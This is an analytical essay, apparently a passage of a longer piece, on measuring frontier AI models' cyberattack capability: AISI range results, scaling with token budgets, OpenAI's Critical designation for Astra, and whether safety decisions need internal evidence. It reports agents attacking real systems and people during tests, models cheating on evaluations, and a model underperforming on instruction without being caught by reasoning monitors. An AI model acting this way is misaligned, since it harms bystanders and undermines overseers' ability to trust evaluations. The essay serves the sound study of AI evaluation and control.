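Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three successes versus six would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 was two in ten, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record is compatible with a true rate of about 74%.

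A long chain of steps also exaggerates small differences in skill. Suppose, as a simplification, that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and that a run ends at the first failure. A model that gets each step right with probability p then finishes with probability

P(complete) = p³².

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes 3% of its runs. At 96.3% per step it finishes 30%, and at 98.4% it finishes 60%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step can double the number of completed runs. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but a sudden jump in completed runs on a cyber range still need not mean a sudden jump in any one skill.

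Failure at one step can also hide a model's skill at every later step. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The test therefore provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, and AISI did not conclude that it was bad at this.

All these networks were easier targets than a well-defended company. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the results do not prove that AI can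 reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Both can be right, because AISI means that the same models could do better on the same network with more help, which does not conflict with Haigh's point that real networks may be harder to attack.

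### Computing budgets and tools

AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, which means that the model would complete 80% of the cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if it could use 2.5 million tokens on each and the tasks resembled those in the test set. This claim has the form of the conditional analysis of a disposition, and its conditions include the token budget and the kind of task.

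AISI deliberately set a low budget so that results from different years would be comparable, and says that without the limit the latest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin, but the size of the margin is hard to estimate because the longest task takes an expert only 12 hours.

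On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven earlier models on two ranges, found that performance rises with the logarithm of the budget and saw no plateau. In symbols,

steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(tokens),

so each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of steps, b. An invented model that completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million would be expected to complete 22 with a billion. The line has to stop somewhere, since the larger range has only 32 steps, but nobody can tell from the line where.

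Time limits also affect measured success rates. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. The cost of a success may be more useful than the success rate for judging danger, since a few hundred dollars would deter few attackers.

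Tools raise a harder problem, because the most realistic ones are dangerous to give a model. AISI used to give its agents internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems and people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and later ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The precaution is sensible, but an attacker's agents would have internet access, so the scores may understate what the same weights could do outside the test.

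### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

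On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, presents the evidence from benchmarks, supervised trials by OpenAI's experts and tests by an outside company, Irregular.

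Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The benchmark gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely, so a model that succeeded in half its attempts at each flaw would still get full credit for about 97% of them. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had memorized some of the answers. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that. OpenAI built a second test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unreported flaws.

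A shortcut of this kind makes a benchmark score unreliable, but it may still be evidence of a dangerous capability. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets around the security of a hacking test may have shown exactly the skill that worried the testers, though on a different target, whereas getting around a mathematics test doesn't show that a model can do mathematics.

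In the expert trials, Astra attacked a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's staff supervised it but were not allowed to offer ideas. The model had web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of the task. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. When the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

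Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, according to the system card.

The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes expert trials on two, and its outside tester, Irregular, reported negative results on the hardest targets. OpenAI was therefore extrapolating to untested targets when it said that the model could do this across many well-protected systems. If it was wrong, it erred on the side of caution. It also treats all its evaluations as lower bounds, so failures in Irregular's tests could not cancel out successes in its own. The December results on Zero Energy later gave the second condition some support, because the models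 had only a goal and had to find their own route, although the network was simulated.

In November, OpenAI also classed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### What researchers know about the internals

OpenAI's published case for the Critical designation is based entirely on behaviour. Its two announcements and the cybersecurity assessment in the Astra system card cite no circuit, feature or probe for attack skill, and neither do AISI's accounts of its ranges.

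Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI's safeguards have included classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. Such a classifier can detect that a conversation concerns an attack but, as with the probes on Rathi and Radford's filtered models, this is poor evidence that the model could carry out the attack.

The closest research on model internals concerns knowledge of computer security. Li and colleagues tried to make a model unlearn this knowledge, and Roland and colleagues confined it to a removable module. Neither group tested whether its model could still attack a network.

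Probes did affect one result in the Astra system card, though in biology rather than cybersecurity. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI used what it calls probes to identify the refusals and counted them as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate. OpenAI does not explain there whether these probes read activations or only the answers. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the adjustment raised the score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold, so Astra passed three of the four thresholds for the High level instead of two. Because the probes only identified refusals, they provided no evidence of what the model knew about biology.

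### A capability made of several others

Nanda and colleagues destroyed a network's ability to add by removing ten directions. The ability to break into a company's systems is unlikely to depend on so few, because such an attack takes planning, programming, searching for flaws and remembering what has already been tried. A language model also uses these abilities for harmless work. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes its cyber ranges as requiring "chaining heterogeneous capabilities".

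AISI's results fit this description. AISI found that one leading open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Its individual skills were thus more advanced than its ability to combine them over a long attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack capability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, training may never produce any structure specific to attacks.

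Part of the basis for a model's cyberattack capability may lie outside the neural network. A run on Zero Energy lasted many hours and used tens of millions of tokens, and an agent can keep its notes from the early hours as text. Using subagents also spreads the work over many conversations. Deleting the notes halfway through might end the attack even if the weights stayed the same.

A composite capability would be easier to rule out than a simple one in one respect. If an attack requires several abilities, evaluators only have to show that the model lacks one of them, rather than exclude every possible way of carrying out the attack. For instance, a model that could not keep track of a task beyond ten steps would fail a 32-step attack however well it could program.

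But a tool or a person can supply the missing ability. A file can serve as memory, another program can search for flaws, and a person can do the planning. Help Net Security notes that AISI expects better scaffolding or human guidance to improve the results on Zero Energy, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The argument that a model can't carry out an attack because it lacks an ability therefore holds only if nobody can easily supply that ability.

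Because of the same structure, destroying the model's programming ability would stop the attacks but also remove much of what people want the model for. To remove only the ability to attack, developers would need to find something that attacks require and harmless programming does not, and the two may differ mainly in whose software the model is working on.

### Dispositions that depend on surroundings

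Lewis assumed that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. But Jennifer McKitrick, who also defends bare dispositions, argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, so two perfect duplicates could differ in them because their surroundings differ. Her examples include weight, visibility and vulnerability. An astronaut weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, although her body has not changed.

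McKitrick argues that these properties have the usual marks of a disposition. Each has a characteristic manifestation that appears in certain circumstances, and each supports a claim about what would happen in those circumstances. For example, a heavy object would push down a scale if placed on it. Someone who says that weight is not a disposition because it depends on gravity has to explain why it has every other mark of one.

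McKitrick's opponents can reply that an intrinsic disposition lies behind each extrinsic one. Shoemaker's key stops opening his door when someone changes the lock, but it can still open locks of the old shape. That is true, but McKitrick can accept it and still hold that the power to open this door is a genuine disposition, which the key has lost. That power is also usually the one that matters to a householder.

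OpenAI's first condition describes an extrinsic disposition in this sense. Whether a model can exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" depends on how those systems are currently built. If their makers removed every flaw the model could find, it would no longer meet the condition, even with the same weights. OpenAI's summary of Astra's ability also includes the phrase "with the right tools and access". Even a complete study of a model's weights could not establish that it has such an ability, because the study would leave out the systems and the tools.

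The opponents' reply suggests separating what depends on the model from what depends on its target. A model's ability to find flaws in a given kind of software, with given tools, depends on its weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights has that ability. Whether a bank's network contains that kind of software depends on the bank. OpenAI reported the flaws that Astra found so that the software's makers could repair them. Those repairs would stop the model from using those flaws but would barely affect its ability to find others.

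Identical weights are therefore not enough to show that a test result still applies. A better agent scaffold, cheaper tokens or a newly published tool can increase what the same model can do in the world, and repairs to a network can reduce it. Zero Energy's systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so even AISI's strongest result is specific to a point in time.

### Whether safety decisions need internal evidence

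When a model succeeds at an attack, there is a strong argument for judging it by its behaviour alone. Astra broke into a real browser in a laboratory, and no discovery about its circuits could show that it lacked the ability to do so with the tools it had. The browser would be no safer if Astra's method turned out to be a collection of heuristics. Behavioural tests also include the tools and the target, which an analysis of the weights leaves out.

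In August, OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it could no longer rule the capability out, weeks before it was confident that Astra had it. Under a rule like this, a developer adds protection even when the evidence is weak, and doesn't have to prove that a model lacks the capability or wait for interpretability research.

A rule of this kind still requires a way to decide that a model does not need the stricter controls. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, and concluded that Astra was below High for AI self-improvement. Those conclusions rest partly on what the models failed to do. In 2024, AISI published a template for the part of a safety case meant to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Any such argument must address the possibility that the model failed because its budget was too small, its scaffold was poor or it deliberately underperformed.

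Larger budgets and better scaffolds address the first two possibilities. The Astra system card gives reason for concern about the third. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without being detected by the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has mostly seen such evasion when it asked for it, so this is not evidence that Astra held back on the cyber tests, where it did extremely well. But the finding weakens any future claim that a model failed a test because it lacked the ability, and OpenAI says it reinforces the need for auditing methods that go beyond the model's written reasoning.

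An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose evaluators think it equally likely that a model has a capability or lacks it. If the model has it, there is a 20% chance that it holds back and fails, and otherwise a 10% chance that the test misses the capability. The chance of failure for a model that has the capability is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. A model without it always fails. After a failed test, the probability that the capability is present is

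0.28 / (0.28 + 1) = 22%.

Improving the test until it never misses a cooperative model lowers this only to 0.2 / 1.2, or 17%. If the evaluators instead keep the imperfect test but establish that the model was not holding back, the figure falls to 0.1 / 1.1, or 9%. In this example, a reliable internal sign of holding back would be more useful than a perfect test, and evaluators could use it without finding a circuit for hacking.

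A sign that a model is underperforming would be easier to find than proof that it lacks a cyberattack capability, because the proof would have to cover every combination of abilities and every tool an attacker might add. Evaluators could check the sign on password-locked models, where they know when the model is underperforming.

Another reason to want internal evidence is that the tests themselves are dangerous. AISI and OpenAI both paused some of their work after agents attacked real targets during evaluations. If researchers could estimate a model's attack skill from its activations on harmless programming tasks, they could run fewer realistic attacks. But they would first have to show that the estimate predicts performance on ranges like Zero Energy, so they would still need behavioural results for at least the first several models.

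Until such methods exist, a developer who is unsure whether a model has the capability can treat it as if it does. The resulting restrictions also hinder people who defend networks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work, and at first gave the advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. Such restrictions are easy to justify when a model has broken into a browser, but harder when it has failed every test. Evidence from inside the model could change the decision in the latter case.
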